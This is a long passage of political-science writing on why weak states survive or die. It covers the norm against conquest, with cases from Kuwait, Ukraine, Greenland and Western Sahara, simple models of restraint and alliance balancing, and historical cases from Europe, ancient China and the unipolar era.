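These kingdoms fought one another. Balinese rivals ended some of the eleven periods, and the Dutch ended the rest. When Dutch troops advanced on the palace of Badung in 1906, the king, his family and his followers walked out towards them dressed in white and died, many by gunfire and others by their own daggers. A list that begins with recognised states would not include this as the violent end of a state.

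Bali was an island of small kingdoms facing a colonial power, so its rate of state death should not be applied to the whole world. State deaths also cluster in time elsewhere. Griffiths and Butcher counted 134 states in 1816. The number fell steeply in the mid-nineteenth century and reached its low point in 1912, but they stress that the pattern varied by region.

### Why small states multiplied after 1945

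Most of the states that have appeared since 1945 were colonies. In 1960 alone, seventeen countries joined the United Nations, sixteen of them African. In *Membership Has Its Privileges*, Fazal and Griffiths (2014) attribute the growth in the number of states to changes in both the supply of independence and the demand for it. Empires had become expensive and hard to defend morally, and because the colonial powers felt these pressures at the same time, they had little chance to transfer colonies to one another. Independence also became more attractive. Fazal and Griffiths counted fewer than nine active secessionist movements in an average year between 1816 and 1944, and 51 in an average year after 1945.

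According to one economic theory of the size of countries, a large country can defend itself more easily and has a large market at home, while a small one can govern closer to what its people want. The advantages of size outweigh the disadvantages when conquest is common and there is little trade, but a small state can do well when conquest is rare and it can sell abroad. A new state can also get loans from the International Monetary Fund and aid from the United Nations. Montenegro, with about 600,000 people, became independent in 2006 with these advantages. Morocco entered the international system in 1856 without them and lost its independence within sixty years.

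Decolonisation did not restore the polities that had died, because governments recognised colonies as states within their imperial borders and mostly ignored the peoples and kingdoms inside them. Buganda had been an independent kingdom in the nineteenth century, but Britain refused it separate independence in 1960, two years before Uganda became a state. Three of Buganda's neighbours, Bunyoro, Ankole and Toro, are among the 120 entries that Butcher and Griffiths added, and all three ended between 1893 and 1900. Uganda has survived so far, as Waltz bet it would, but at least four earlier states died on its territory.

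Inequality alone cannot explain this record. European empires were far stronger than the kingdoms of Africa and Southeast Asia in 1900, and nearly all of those kingdoms disappeared. The nuclear-armed United States and Soviet Union had an even greater advantage over the new states of the 1960s, yet nearly all of those states survived. Fazal and Griffiths add that the decline of conquest has made the world safer for states, though not necessarily for their citizens.

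## The rule against conquest since 1945

A European government that conquered an African kingdom in the 1890s could expect other European governments to recognize the land as its own. By the 1960s a conqueror could no longer count on that. Most governments had by then adopted the territorial integrity norm, under which no state may change a border by force, and Fazal credits this norm with much of the fall in state deaths. If she is right, weak states owe part of their safety to an agreement that conquerors may not keep the land they take. That agreement could lapse, so it matters who upholds it and what they give up to do so.

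### How conquest stopped giving title

For centuries, states could lawfully acquire land by winning a war. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius held that states should honour a peace treaty even if it took territory from the loser unjustly, because otherwise no treaty could end a war. In an essay for Aeon, Kerry Goettlich of City St George's, University of London, asks why the United States, the state most capable of large conquests, came to oppose them.

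In *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, Goettlich looks for the origins of the norm against conquest in the imperial period around 1900, well before the post-war order that scholars usually credit. Part of his explanation is that American expansion changed at that time. Settlers had driven it westward, and once they had crossed the continent there was no obvious next step. The sociologist William Graham Sumner thought it pointless to conquer a "civilised" people, because a trade agreement would bring the same benefits, while ruling an "uncivilised" one would strain the doctrine that all men are equal. In 1899 John Hay, the secretary of state, asked the other great powers to let all nations trade on equal terms in China. In terms of the restraint condition, American leaders were coming to believe that *g*, the gain from leaving a country alone, exceeded *v*, the gain from holding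 it. They did not apply this everywhere, since the United States had taken the Philippines from Spain only months before Hay's request.

Fazal makes a similar point in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), noting that US president Woodrow Wilson could easily defend territorial integrity because the United States had finished its own conquests. He favoured independence for the Poles but did not respond to pleas from Egyptians and Indians. Under the 1919 Covenant of the League of Nations, members promised to respect one another's territory, but the League had no army to enforce this promise.

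In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, fifteen governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and most others soon joined them. The pact set no penalties for breaking it. When the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931 and set up a puppet state there, Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, announced that the United States would recognise no situation or treaty that resulted from a breach of the pact. The League's members soon took the same position. The Stimson doctrine extended the promise not to fight with a rule about what the winner could legally own. Japan still held Manchuria until its defeat in 1945.

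Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter (1945) prohibits the threat or use of force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence". In 1970 the General Assembly added that states should not recognise territory acquired this way as lawfully held. Goettlich points out that the rule protects borders created by older conquests as firmly as any others. Governments have been lenient when a former colony took land from a colonial empire, as when India seized Goa from Portugal in 1961.

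### What a conqueror loses

The rule depends on other governments making conquered land less valuable to the conqueror. They can do this in four ways, each of which lowers *t* or *v* in the restraint condition.

Other states can refuse to recognise a conquest. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 and still has troops in the north, where only Turkey recognises the government. Flights from most of the world must stop in Turkey first, and foreigners who buy houses there risk lawsuits from the Greek Cypriots who owned them. Non-recognition can therefore make conquered land less profitable even when nobody tries to take it back.

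Sanctions reduce a conqueror's income from its own economy as well as from the land it seized. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, far more than Moscow could have lost from any boycott of Crimean wine.

Refusing to recognise a conquest keeps the earlier legal claim to the territory alive. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and all three restored their independence in 1991. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975 and left in 1999. In both cases the occupier gave way mainly because of its own political crisis, but the surviving claim meant that other governments had an independent state ready to recognise.

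Finally, other states can expel the conqueror by force. They rarely do, but it is much the most expensive outcome for the conqueror.

The table uses the earlier case in which seizing the weak state is worth more than leaving it alone (*g* = 3, *t* = 10, *v* = 2.5 and *d* = 0.9). With these values, leaving it alone is worth 30. The size of each response is an assumption.

| Response by other states | Assumed effect | Value of seizing | Who bears the cost |
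|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 32.5 | The victim |
| Non-recognition | *v* falls to 2.2 | 29.8 | Firms that give up business in the territory |
| Sanctions | *v* falls to 2 | 28 | Traders and consumers in the states that impose them |
| Denied title | A 2 per cent chance of losing the land in each later period | 28.7 | Governments that keep an old quarrel open |
| Armed reversal | A one-in-ten chance of an immediate loss of 30 | 29.5 | Soldiers and taxpayers |

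Each response is enough to deter seizure here because seizure was only slightly better than restraint without it. A leader who puts *t* at 20, perhaps because he regards the land as his nation's birthright, would seize it in every row.

### Kuwait in 1990 and 1991

Iraq overran Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Kuwait had about two million inhabitants and roughly a tenth of the world's proven oil reserves, and Iraq owed it billions of dollars from the recent Iran-Iraq war. Iraq stood to cancel the debt and gain the oil by conquering Kuwait, so both *t* and *v* were large in the model's terms.

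Other states used all four responses within seven months. On the day of the invasion, the Security Council demanded a withdrawal, and the United States froze Iraq's assets, along with Kuwait's so that Iraq could not spend them. Four days later the Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq. When Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, announced the annexation of Kuwait, the Council unanimously declared it void. In November it authorised members to use force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. An American-led coalition of more than thirty countries began bombing two days after that deadline and drove the Iraqi army out in a ground campaign of about a hundred hours. A United Nations commission then used part of Iraq's oil revenue to pay about $52 billion in compensation, and made the last payment in 2022.

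Sanctions had not made Saddam leave Kuwait by January, although supporters of waiting could say that five months was too short a trial. Reversing the conquest by force depended on unusually favourable conditions. The Soviet Union, which could have vetoed the use of force, wanted good relations with Washington. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, Saudi Arabia offered bases next door, and other governments paid most of the American costs. The coalition was also many times stronger than Iraq, so it easily met Hart's requirement that those who defend a rule be stronger than those who break it. Thirty countries might have taken much longer to send armies to defend a country of two million people that had no oil.

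### Counting conquests

The three best-known measurements of conquest differ in what they count.

Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, found that about 80 per cent of wars over territory between 1648 and 1945 led to a redistribution of land, against about 30 per cent of the forty he counted afterwards. The last successful case on his list was Morocco's absorption of Western Sahara in the mid-1970s. Because his study covers only wars, it can miss land that a state took without one.

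In *The Internationalists* (2017), Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro reviewed the territorial changes recorded since 1816 and separated conquests from peaceful transfers. Between 1816 and 1928, conquerors took an average of about 295,000 square kilometres a year, roughly the size of Italy. After 1948, they took about 15,000 a year. An average state's annual risk of losing land to conquest fell from 1.33 per cent, or about once in 75 years, to 0.17 per cent, or once in nearly 600 years.

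Hathaway and Shapiro credit the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact with the decline of conquest, but Germany, Italy and Japan all made conquests in the two decades after it. Conquest declined only after the Second World War, when American dominance and nuclear weapons could also explain the change. They reply that the victors largely undid conquests made after 1928 and let most earlier ones stand, which suggests that the pact set the dividing line. This is good evidence that the pact mattered to the settlement, though the Soviet Union kept the Baltic states, which it had annexed in 1940, and Japan lost Korea and Taiwan, which it had held since long before 1928.

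In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, counts attempts at conquest, including small ones. He finds that attempts to take whole states became rare, while attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, challengers have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war, which Altman calls a fait accompli. They tend to pick places with few inhabitants and no garrison, so that the victim must either accept the loss or start the fighting.

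*By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017) counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, against 13 cases in which an open threat made a state hand over territory. According to a summary by Dartmouth's Dickey Center, the same author's book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024.

The average area seized depends almost entirely on the largest conquests, so a hundred seized reefs would hardly change Hathaway and Shapiro's figure. The counts all show that whole countries are much safer from conquest than they were, but their results differ on whether governments have given up taking land by force. Altman's evidence on that question is the most direct, because only he looked for seizures that never became wars.

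Seizures of small territories can still lead to war. Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, when they had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines. Its generals expected Britain to protest and then negotiate. Britain sent a fleet instead, and about 900 people died before it retook the islands. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of disputed land seldom explains such attempts, which often stem from the career ambitions of officers who want to be seen seizing territory. A rule that deters conquest by making land less valuable therefore does little to stop these officers.

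### Why large conquests became rare

Altman doubts that the norm caused the change. He finds that most of the evidence for its effect is weaker in his data, and he regards the shift in conquest as a symptom of war's decline, not its cause. If states had come to reject any taking of land, they should have stopped taking small pieces too. They seem instead to avoid seizures likely to start a war.

Other explanations also fit the timing. Factories, services and trade have made land a smaller part of national wealth, so *v* fell while *g* rose. *Holding the World Together?* (2025), by the Stanford political scientist Schultz, cites research showing that richer and less resource-dependent states make fewer territorial claims. But an industrial economy can still be worth seizing. Germany, for example, extracted enormous payments from occupied France. This explanation is weakest for oil and other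 minerals, which a conqueror can sell without the population's goodwill.

Nuclear weapons help explain why the great powers have not fought over each other's land or that of close allies, but not why Botswana has kept its borders. They can also protect a conqueror. Nobody proposed to drive nuclear-armed Russia out of Crimea the way the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait.

American power explains Kuwait better than it explains the full record. The United States tolerated Israel's territorial gains in 1967 and Turkey's in 1974. Schultz also describes regions whose borders stayed stable without much American help. Latin American states had settled most of their disputes by the 1930s, and none reopened a settled border during the Second World War. Newly independent African governments accepted colonial borders because almost all of them had neighbours or groups within their own borders that could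 have demanded changes. In a formal model, Hintson and Schultz find that fear of setting off such demands can support mutual restraint, but only under restrictive conditions, and even then other outcomes are always possible.

Fazal's best evidence for the norm is that the United States left the borders of Afghanistan and Iraq in place after invading them, when it could have taken land. She nevertheless counts the occupations that followed as violent state deaths. We would also expect the borders to stay the same if the United States had no use for the land. The cases do show that the rule leaves governments unprotected, since a powerful state can overthrow a government, or capture a president as American forces did in Venezuela in January 2026, without changing any borders.

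The explanations probably reinforced one another. Restraint became attractive because states had less to gain from taking land and feared war. The norm against conquest then made it harder to profit from the attempts that still occurred. It would matter most where the gains from conquest are still high, and recent events have tested it there.

### Whether conquest is returning

In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), published in *Foreign Affairs*, Fazal calls the norm against conquest a crumbling pillar of the post-war order. She regards Russia's attempt to capture an entire sovereign country as an outlier and expects such attempts to stay rare for now. Her main worry is that Russia might keep part of Ukraine, especially with international recognition, and so tempt others. She also thinks small seizures in places with disputed jurisdiction may damage the norm more than attempts to take whole countries,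 because they are least likely to provoke a response. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, focus more on the United States, arguing that President Donald Trump's threats to take territory by force undermine the principle that dates from 1928.

Schultz gives a less alarming estimate, that 80 per cent of pairs of neighbouring states either never had a territorial dispute or settled their latest one at least twenty years ago. Only 7 per cent, or twenty-four pairs, have an active dispute that has involved military force or threats in the past two decades. New disputes are very rare between neighbours who have gone twenty years without one, partly because traders, police and tax offices on both sides come to depend on a fixed border. He thinks existing disputes are more likely to be dangerous, through escalation, than a general scramble for land, though he accepts that a great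 power with large territorial aims could change this.

There is some evidence that one violation of the norm encourages others. Schultz cites an experiment in which Chinese respondents prompted to think about Russia's invasion of Ukraine were more likely to see force against Taiwan as morally justified. He also reports the view of the legal scholars Ingrid Brunk and Monica Hakimi that the norm is more likely to erode than to recover, because its challengers are powerful and the United States has lost credibility as its advocate. However, finding an invasion morally justified in a survey is very different from launching one, and a Chinese leader would presumably also consider naval strength.

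Moses, in *The New Politics of Territorial Expansion*, finds an older weakness in the post-war order. The norm against conquest conflicts with the norm against genocide and other atrocities, which can call for military intervention. Russia has exploited this conflict, citing Kosovo when it annexed Crimea in 2014. NATO had bombed Serbia in 1999 to protect Kosovo, which declared independence in 2008.

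### Ukraine and the price of a settlement

Russian troops took Crimea almost without bloodshed, much as Altman's argument would predict, and Russia then annexed it. The response was mild, and in 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine. That September it claimed four more regions, including land its army did not hold. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against the annexations, but the General Assembly then voted 143 to 5 to declare them invalid.

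The rule did not prevent Russia's war against Ukraine, and Ukraine has retaken only some of the land Russia seized. In 2022 Ukrainian counter-offensives recovered most of the occupied part of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson, which Russia had claimed to annex weeks earlier. Non-recognition, sanctions and Western arms have made Russia's remaining gains far more expensive. Russia holds roughly a fifth of Ukraine, but Ukraine survives as a state and keeps its legal claim to the occupied land.

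The settlement talks now concern that claim as much as the front line. *Day one in Abu Dhabi* (Zoria, 2026) reported that when American, Russian and Ukrainian delegations met there on 10 November 2026, Russia still demanded the rest of Donetsk, a region it had failed to conquer completely. Days later, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told reporters of a plan for Donetsk and Luhansk that he was hearing for the first time, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington's negotiation tactics* (2026). By late November the two sides had no agreement. Glavred's *Trump hurries to make peace by January, Putin demands Donbas* (2026) reports that Jared Kushner, an American envoy, had acknowledged a deadlock over territory. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Washington wants a deal by early January, before Democrats take control of Congress.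 Trump denies setting a deadline. Proto Thema's *Time Is Running Out* (2026) adds that his administration has reduced military and economic aid to Ukraine, which weakens Kyiv's bargaining position.

A ceasefire along the present line would leave Russia with land but without title, much like Turkey in northern Cyprus. If Ukraine signed the land away, or the United States recognised Russia's ownership, Russia would have title too. Zelensky published a draft in December 2025 that tried to avoid this choice. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha (2026), both armies would pull back from part of the Donbas, international forces would guard a free economic zone there, and Ukrainians would vote on the arrangement after a ceasefire of at least sixty days.

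The norm may make a treaty harder to reach. Before 1945, a state that gave up a province could hope to win it back in the next war. If Ukraine signed away territory now, the loss would be close to final, since retaking the land by force would break the rule that Ukraine relies on. A government in that position has good reason to prefer even an unsatisfactory ceasefire to a peace treaty.

### Greenland and a threat from the rule's main sponsor

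Greenland, with about 57,000 inhabitants, governs itself within the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO ally of the United States. *Denmark Rejects Trump's Claim US Has Secured Greenland, Says Island Remains Danish* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Trump threatened to take the island by military force and announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. Article 2(4) covers threats of force, so the threat itself broke the rule. European governments discussed retaliating with tariffs and other measures.

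The dispute ended in a bargain. The *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (White House, 2026), made with the governments of Denmark and Greenland, amends a 1951 defence agreement. It allows the United States to build two more bases and expand its existing one, and restricts investment from countries the parties consider security threats. It also reaffirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. Dazio and Manenkov (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and US*, that Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November and that its terms would still apply after independence. Denmark's parliament ratified it unanimously on 19 November.

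Trump claimed that the deal would give the United States "permanent control" of Greenland's security. Denmark and Greenland rejected this reading, according to The Irish Times' *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory’s sovereignty* (2026). In late November he told reporters that "we got Greenland", and Danish officials corrected him again.

The border has survived, which is evidence for the norm. But the weaker side made new concessions to keep it, even though the 1951 agreement already gave American forces wide access. This resembles the earlier case in which a weak actor makes restraint worthwhile for a stronger one by offering better terms. If Greenland became independent from Denmark, its government would inherit foreign bases and limits on its choice of investors, so it would lack some of the autonomy that usually comes with independence.

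### Western Sahara after fifty years

Western Sahara was a Spanish colony and not yet a state when Morocco moved in during 1975. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence, fought Morocco until a ceasefire in 1991. The United Nations sent a mission to monitor the ceasefire and organise a referendum, which never took place. Morocco controls most of the territory, and the United States recognised its sovereignty there in 2020.

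For decades the Security Council treated the status of Western Sahara as open. In Resolution 2797, adopted on 31 October 2025, it moved closer to Morocco's position, saying that genuine autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty could be the most feasible solution. The resolution did not transfer title to Morocco, but it favoured Morocco's preferred outcome in the negotiations.

A year later the United States went further with a draft that would have made the Moroccan plan the "only basis" for talks and removed the word "referendum" from the mission's name, according to ABC Color's *El Polisario expresa su preocupación por el fin de la Minurso* (2026). On 30 October 2026 the draft won eleven votes, but Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft that would simply have extended the mission won only three votes, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara*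 (2026), so the mission's mandate lapsed. Morocco's royal cabinet welcomed this as the end of "a 35-year chapter" and called for the Council to stop considering the question, while promising to keep the ceasefire, according to allAfrica's *North Africa* (2026). Polisario welcomed the veto but wanted the mission to continue as the parties had agreed in 1991.

Other governments' refusal to recognize annexation helped East Timor and the Baltic states because their occupiers weakened before those governments lost interest. In Western Sahara, Morocco held on until that interest faded. Its success makes conquest more attractive to any state patient enough to wait for recognition, although the lesson may not apply widely, since no existing state disappeared.

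### What the rule needs from the strongest states

The rule against conquest relies on the strongest states to restrain themselves. A coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait, but none could have expelled the United States from Greenland if it had seized the island. Europeans could only make a seizure more expensive through tariffs, and Denmark could offer it bases. When the violator is the state that usually leads enforcement, the rule depends on how much that state values restraint and on what consequences voters, legislators and allies can impose.

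Other states also have to withhold recognition of conquests when they could gain something by granting it. This is much less demanding than sanctions or war, but it means giving up a useful bargaining chip. Trump recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020, the latter as part of a deal in which Morocco restored ties with Israel. One such concession may do little harm, but if they become routine, a conqueror can treat non-recognition as temporary.

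The rule also depends on someone occasionally paying to enforce it, and on the permanent members of the Security Council not blocking enforcement. Since 2014, Russia's veto and nuclear weapons have ruled out anything like the 1991 response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. European governments may replace some American support for Ukraine, but their help will not reassure every weak state. Schultz notes that American reluctance over Ukraine does not imply that Washington would abandon Guyana, where Venezuela claims two-thirds of the territory.

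Most borders do not need much outside protection, because the states on either side do not want to move them. But if the strongest states stopped upholding the rule against conquest, a small country next to a great power that wanted its land would have to rely on its own army, on allies, or on the terms it could get from that neighbour.

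## Balancing and alliances against the strongest

A weak state whose neighbour wants its land may find allies because other strong states do not want that neighbour to grow. When German troops entered Belgium in August 1914 on their way to France, Britain went to war. It had promised in an 1839 treaty to uphold Belgium's neutrality, and its ministers did not want a rival great power on the coast facing their own. Belgium gained an ally many times its size, largely because Britain was protecting its own security.

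Balancing means building up arms or joining allies to check a stronger or more threatening actor. Waltz expected it wherever independent states want to survive. A state that grows too strong alarms the others, who arm, copy its methods and combine against it. A weak state can benefit from this even without shared rules or goodwill. Balancers lower *t* in the restraint condition by increasing what an attacker would lose, but they may stop when another arrangement suits them better, as happened to Poland and many buffer states.

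### Power and threat

The American political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, not simply against power. How threatening a state seems depends on its total resources, nearness, ability to attack and apparent intentions. Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states were more likely to ally against a threatening power than to side with it, or "bandwagon". Ideology and foreign aid mattered less. His theory also explains why Western Europe and Japan allied with the United States after 1945, although it was the stronger superpower, because the Soviet army was closer and they feared it more.

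Walt explained this preference in an earlier article, *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985). A state that allies with the dominant power has to trust it to stay benevolent, so it is safer to join states that cannot easily dominate their partners.

Walt's theory is better at explaining whom a state will join than whether anyone will stop the strongest state. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) counts an action as balancing only if it aims to check the one state that could dominate the whole system. A small state that seeks the strongest state's help against a nearer threat may be acting sensibly, but it also adds to that state's power. If enough states do this, the strongest state can defeat its main rivals one at a time.

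### Six states against one

Suppose that one state holds 40 per cent of all military strength and six others hold 10 per cent each. Suppose also that allies' strength adds up and the larger side wins. Four of the six can only match the leader, so at least five must combine to stop it. If the leader reaches 51 per cent, even all six others together cannot outweigh it.

| Situation | Leader's side | Most that can oppose it | Can the others outweigh it? |
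|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 60 | Yes, if at least five combine |
| One state stays neutral | 40 | 50 | Yes, if all the other five combine |
| One state joins the leader | 50 | 50 | No |
| The leader conquers one state and can use all its strength | 50 | 50 | No |
| The leader conquers one state and can use half its strength | 45 | 50 | Yes, if all the other five combine |
| The leader reaches 51 per cent | 51 | 49 | No |

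The coalition can still win without one member, but not if that member joins the leader. Conquest is also much more dangerous when the conqueror can use what it captures. If the leader absorbs all of its first victim's strength, it is already safe from the other five, but if it absorbs only half, they can still threaten it.

Even when any five of six threatened states could stop the leader, each has a reason to leave the work to others, because success makes all six safer, including any that did not help. This is a collective-action problem. Suppose that a state values independence at 10 and loses 2 by joining the coalition. Its choice changes the result only if exactly four of the other five join. If each of them is as likely to join as not, this happens about 16 per cent of the time, so joining is worth only about 1.6. If each has an 80 per cent chance of joining, it happens about 41 per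 cent of the time, and joining is worth about 4.1. But if all five are certain to join, they can win without the sixth, which avoids the loss of 2 by staying out.

A state may therefore hold back because it expects too few others to join, or because it expects enough to join without it. Even if each of the six has an 80 per cent chance of joining, fewer than five will do so about one time in three. Governments can reduce this risk with a treaty that takes effect only when the fifth state signs. No state then has to fear fighting alone, although each would still prefer to stay out while the other five sign.

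*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) describes the 1930s as a case of this "buck-passing". When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, breaking the treaties that kept it demilitarised, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that it was time for Britain to take the lead. As the danger grew, some leaders in both countries hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would hold each other in check, or fight until both were exhausted.

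### Distance and the advantage of defence

An army usually fights better from prepared positions on ground it knows. If each unit of strength counts for one and a half in defence, three of the six states can hold off the leader's 40, because their 30 counts as 45. All six together could hold off a leader with up to 60 per cent of the total strength. Distance has a similar effect. If the leader loses a third of its strength crossing a sea, it arrives with about 27, and three states can stop it even without a defensive advantage.

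Both conditions can also slow the coalition down. A state that feels safe behind a sea or a line of forts has less reason to hurry to its neighbour's aid. Christensen and Snyder argue that European leaders passed the buck before 1939 because they thought defence had the advantage, so an ally could hold out without them for a while. They were wrong, and France fell in six weeks in 1940. Before 1914, leaders believed that attack had the advantage and that an ally might collapse quickly, so Germany followed Austria-Hungary into war, and Russia followed France, almost unconditionally. Four years of trench warfare showed that this belief was wrong too. Fear of a quick defeat makes alliances respond faster, but it also lets a quarrel over one small country draw in everybody.

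Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography across their cases, because a barrier's usefulness depends on ships, roads and organisation. The Aegean Sea hindered Persia's attempts to conquer Greece, while Rome moved its armies by sea throughout the Mediterranean.

### Three bids for mastery of Europe

Europe provides the best evidence for balancing. In the sixteenth century, the Habsburgs ruled Spain, Austria, the Low Countries and much of Italy, and drew silver from the Americas. France opposed them for generations, at times with help from the Ottoman Empire and Protestant princes. But the political scientist Victoria Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), doubts that alliances were the main reason the Habsburgs failed. She argues that both the Habsburgs and the French kings weakened themselves by hiring mercenaries, borrowing on ruinous terms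 and selling public offices. Their armies mutinied when the money ran out, and they could seldom hold what they conquered.

Revolutionary France removed much of this weakness by conscripting its own citizens and taxing them directly. Hui thinks Napoleon came close to dominating the continent by 1810. Prussia and Austria supplied troops when he invaded Russia in 1812, and changed sides in 1813, after he had lost most of his army in the Russian winter. Little (2007), in *The Balance of Power in International Relations*, cites Napoleon and Hitler as leaders who eventually faced an overwhelming coalition. But Napoleon's case suggests that states may be most willing to balance against the strongest state once it has begun to weaken.

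Germany's second bid for mastery came even closer to defeating its opponents one by one. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and took part of Poland. By the end of June 1940 Germany had beaten Poland, Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France, and Britain had no great-power ally. The Soviet Union and the United States entered the war in 1941 only after Germany and Japan attacked them. Russia and later the United States repeatedly brought in strength from the edges of the European system, where a conqueror in the middle could not seize it first. If we add two outsiders with 15 units each to the example of six states, a leader with 51 units no longer outweighs all the others combined.

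Balancing preserved the European system, but it did little for many weak states while the wars lasted. Norway had its own government again in 1945 after five years of occupation, while the Baltic states had to wait until 1991.

### The record outside Europe

Political scientists developed balance-of-power theory largely from European history. Kaufman and colleagues tested it on systems they considered independent of that history, including the ancient Middle East under Assyria, Greece and Persia, Rome's rise, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas before and after Columbus, and early modern East Asia. The case studies examine both what states did and what resulted. Balancing includes forming alliances, arming and copying the leading state's methods. A system counts as mainly hierarchical if one unit dominates most of it politically and militarily, even if some neighbours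 remain free.

Domination was the usual result in the eight case studies in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, and Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) concluded that the cases contradict any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. The book also compares them with a larger dataset of the number of great powers in each system, decade by decade. According to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), the dataset covers more than forty systems and 7,500 years. The total presumably adds together systems that existed at the same time, since states have not existed for that long. Balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and most systems moved towards domination by one power, which sometimes lasted for centuries, though Europe was exceptional in avoiding it.

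This is strong evidence against Waltz's claim that balances always return, but it does not mean that half of all attempts to balance fail. If coalitions defeated ten would-be conquerors over 300 years, and an eleventh then built an empire that lasted another 300, half the decades would be unbalanced even though balancing had worked ten times out of eleven. The one failure would still end the weak states' independence for centuries.

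### How Qin unified China

From 656 BC, when Qi led an alliance against Chu, the states of ancient China checked one ambitious rival after another for more than three centuries. Qin, in the far west, was one of the weaker great powers. In 356 BC it began reforms that gave land to every registered man, taxed most of what he produced above subsistence, and conscripted him. Officials chosen for merit replaced nobles and governed down to the household. Other states had tried similar measures, but Qin applied them more thoroughly.

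Hui finds that Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC, but 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BC. Other states responded to those 51 wars with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat it but did not stop its rise. Meanwhile, its six main rivals fought 27 wars among themselves. Qin also took land in small pieces near its own borders, which made each new campaign shorter and each loss seem bearable to its rivals.

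The rivals had trouble seeing which state was most dangerous. Qi was the leading power until about 288 BC, and in 284 BC an alliance of states that feared Qi weakened it permanently. The alliance was a sensible response to threat, but it removed the state best placed to stop Qin. Five years later, Zhao agreed to a peace that protected Qin's rear while Qin seized the western half of Chu.

Qin also divided its opponents with promises and bribes. In 312 BC its king offered Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if Chu would abandon its alliance with Qi. Chu did so, but Qin handed over only six *li*. Chu attacked in anger, lost and had to give land to Qin. Much of our knowledge of such tricks comes from works compiled under the next dynasty, whose writers had reason to make Qin look treacherous, so Hui's counts of wars are better evidence than any one story.

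By 257 BC Qin held about half the system's territory, and Hui judges that the other six states together could no longer match it. Yet in 247 BC an alliance under a single commander from Wei beat Qin and drove it back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Shares of territory are therefore only a rough guide to who will win, because good command can make up for some inferiority and disunity can waste a larger force. In 236 BC the minister Li Si advised Qin's king to conquer the others quickly, before they could recover and ally again. Qin conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC.

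### Why few states balanced against the United States

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States was the only superpower, a situation called unipolarity. Waltz predicted that other states would soon balance against it. No great power formed a military alliance against the United States in the following decade, and European countries cut their defence budgets.

In 1999 Wohlforth argued that the American lead was too large for other states to counterbalance. He defined a unipolar system as one in which a counterbalance is impossible, and expected this one to last for decades. Geography helped preserve the lead, since two oceans separate the United States from the other great powers. A state in Europe or Asia that armed heavily enough to challenge the United States would alarm its neighbours first, and they could turn to Washington for help.

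The United States produced only about 30 per cent of the world's output in 2000. *World Out of Balance* (2011), a journal issue on a book of the same name by Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth, notes that the European Union, China and others together had enough economic power to balance against it. To do so, they would have had to turn that power into armed forces, agree on a command and accept American retaliation in the meantime. Many of them also gained from American protection and trade. These reasons for not balancing fit both the collective-action problem and Walt's view that strength alone does not make a state threatening.

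Some scholars thought that states were balancing in a milder way, by using international institutions and diplomacy to obstruct American policy. T. V. Paul called this "soft balancing", and *Restraining Great Powers* (2018) extends his argument to earlier periods. France, Germany and Russia did this in 2003 when they refused to support the invasion of Iraq in the Security Council, though their opposition did not save Iraq's government. Critics replied that such opposition was ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name.

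Iraq's position is central to Nuno Monteiro's reply to Wohlforth, who had argued that unipolarity is peaceful as well as durable. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Monteiro accepts that unipolarity may last but calculates that the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended. Those years made up less than a tenth of American history but over a quarter of the country's time at war. When there is only one great power, a weak state that quarrels with it has no other to turn to. The weak state may try to get nuclear weapons, which gives the great power a further reason to attack.

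Monteiro counts years of war, not deaths, and most of those years come from one long war in Afghanistan. Unipolarity also prevented war between great powers and made the friends of the United States safer. But he identifies a real loss for weak states that were not among those friends.

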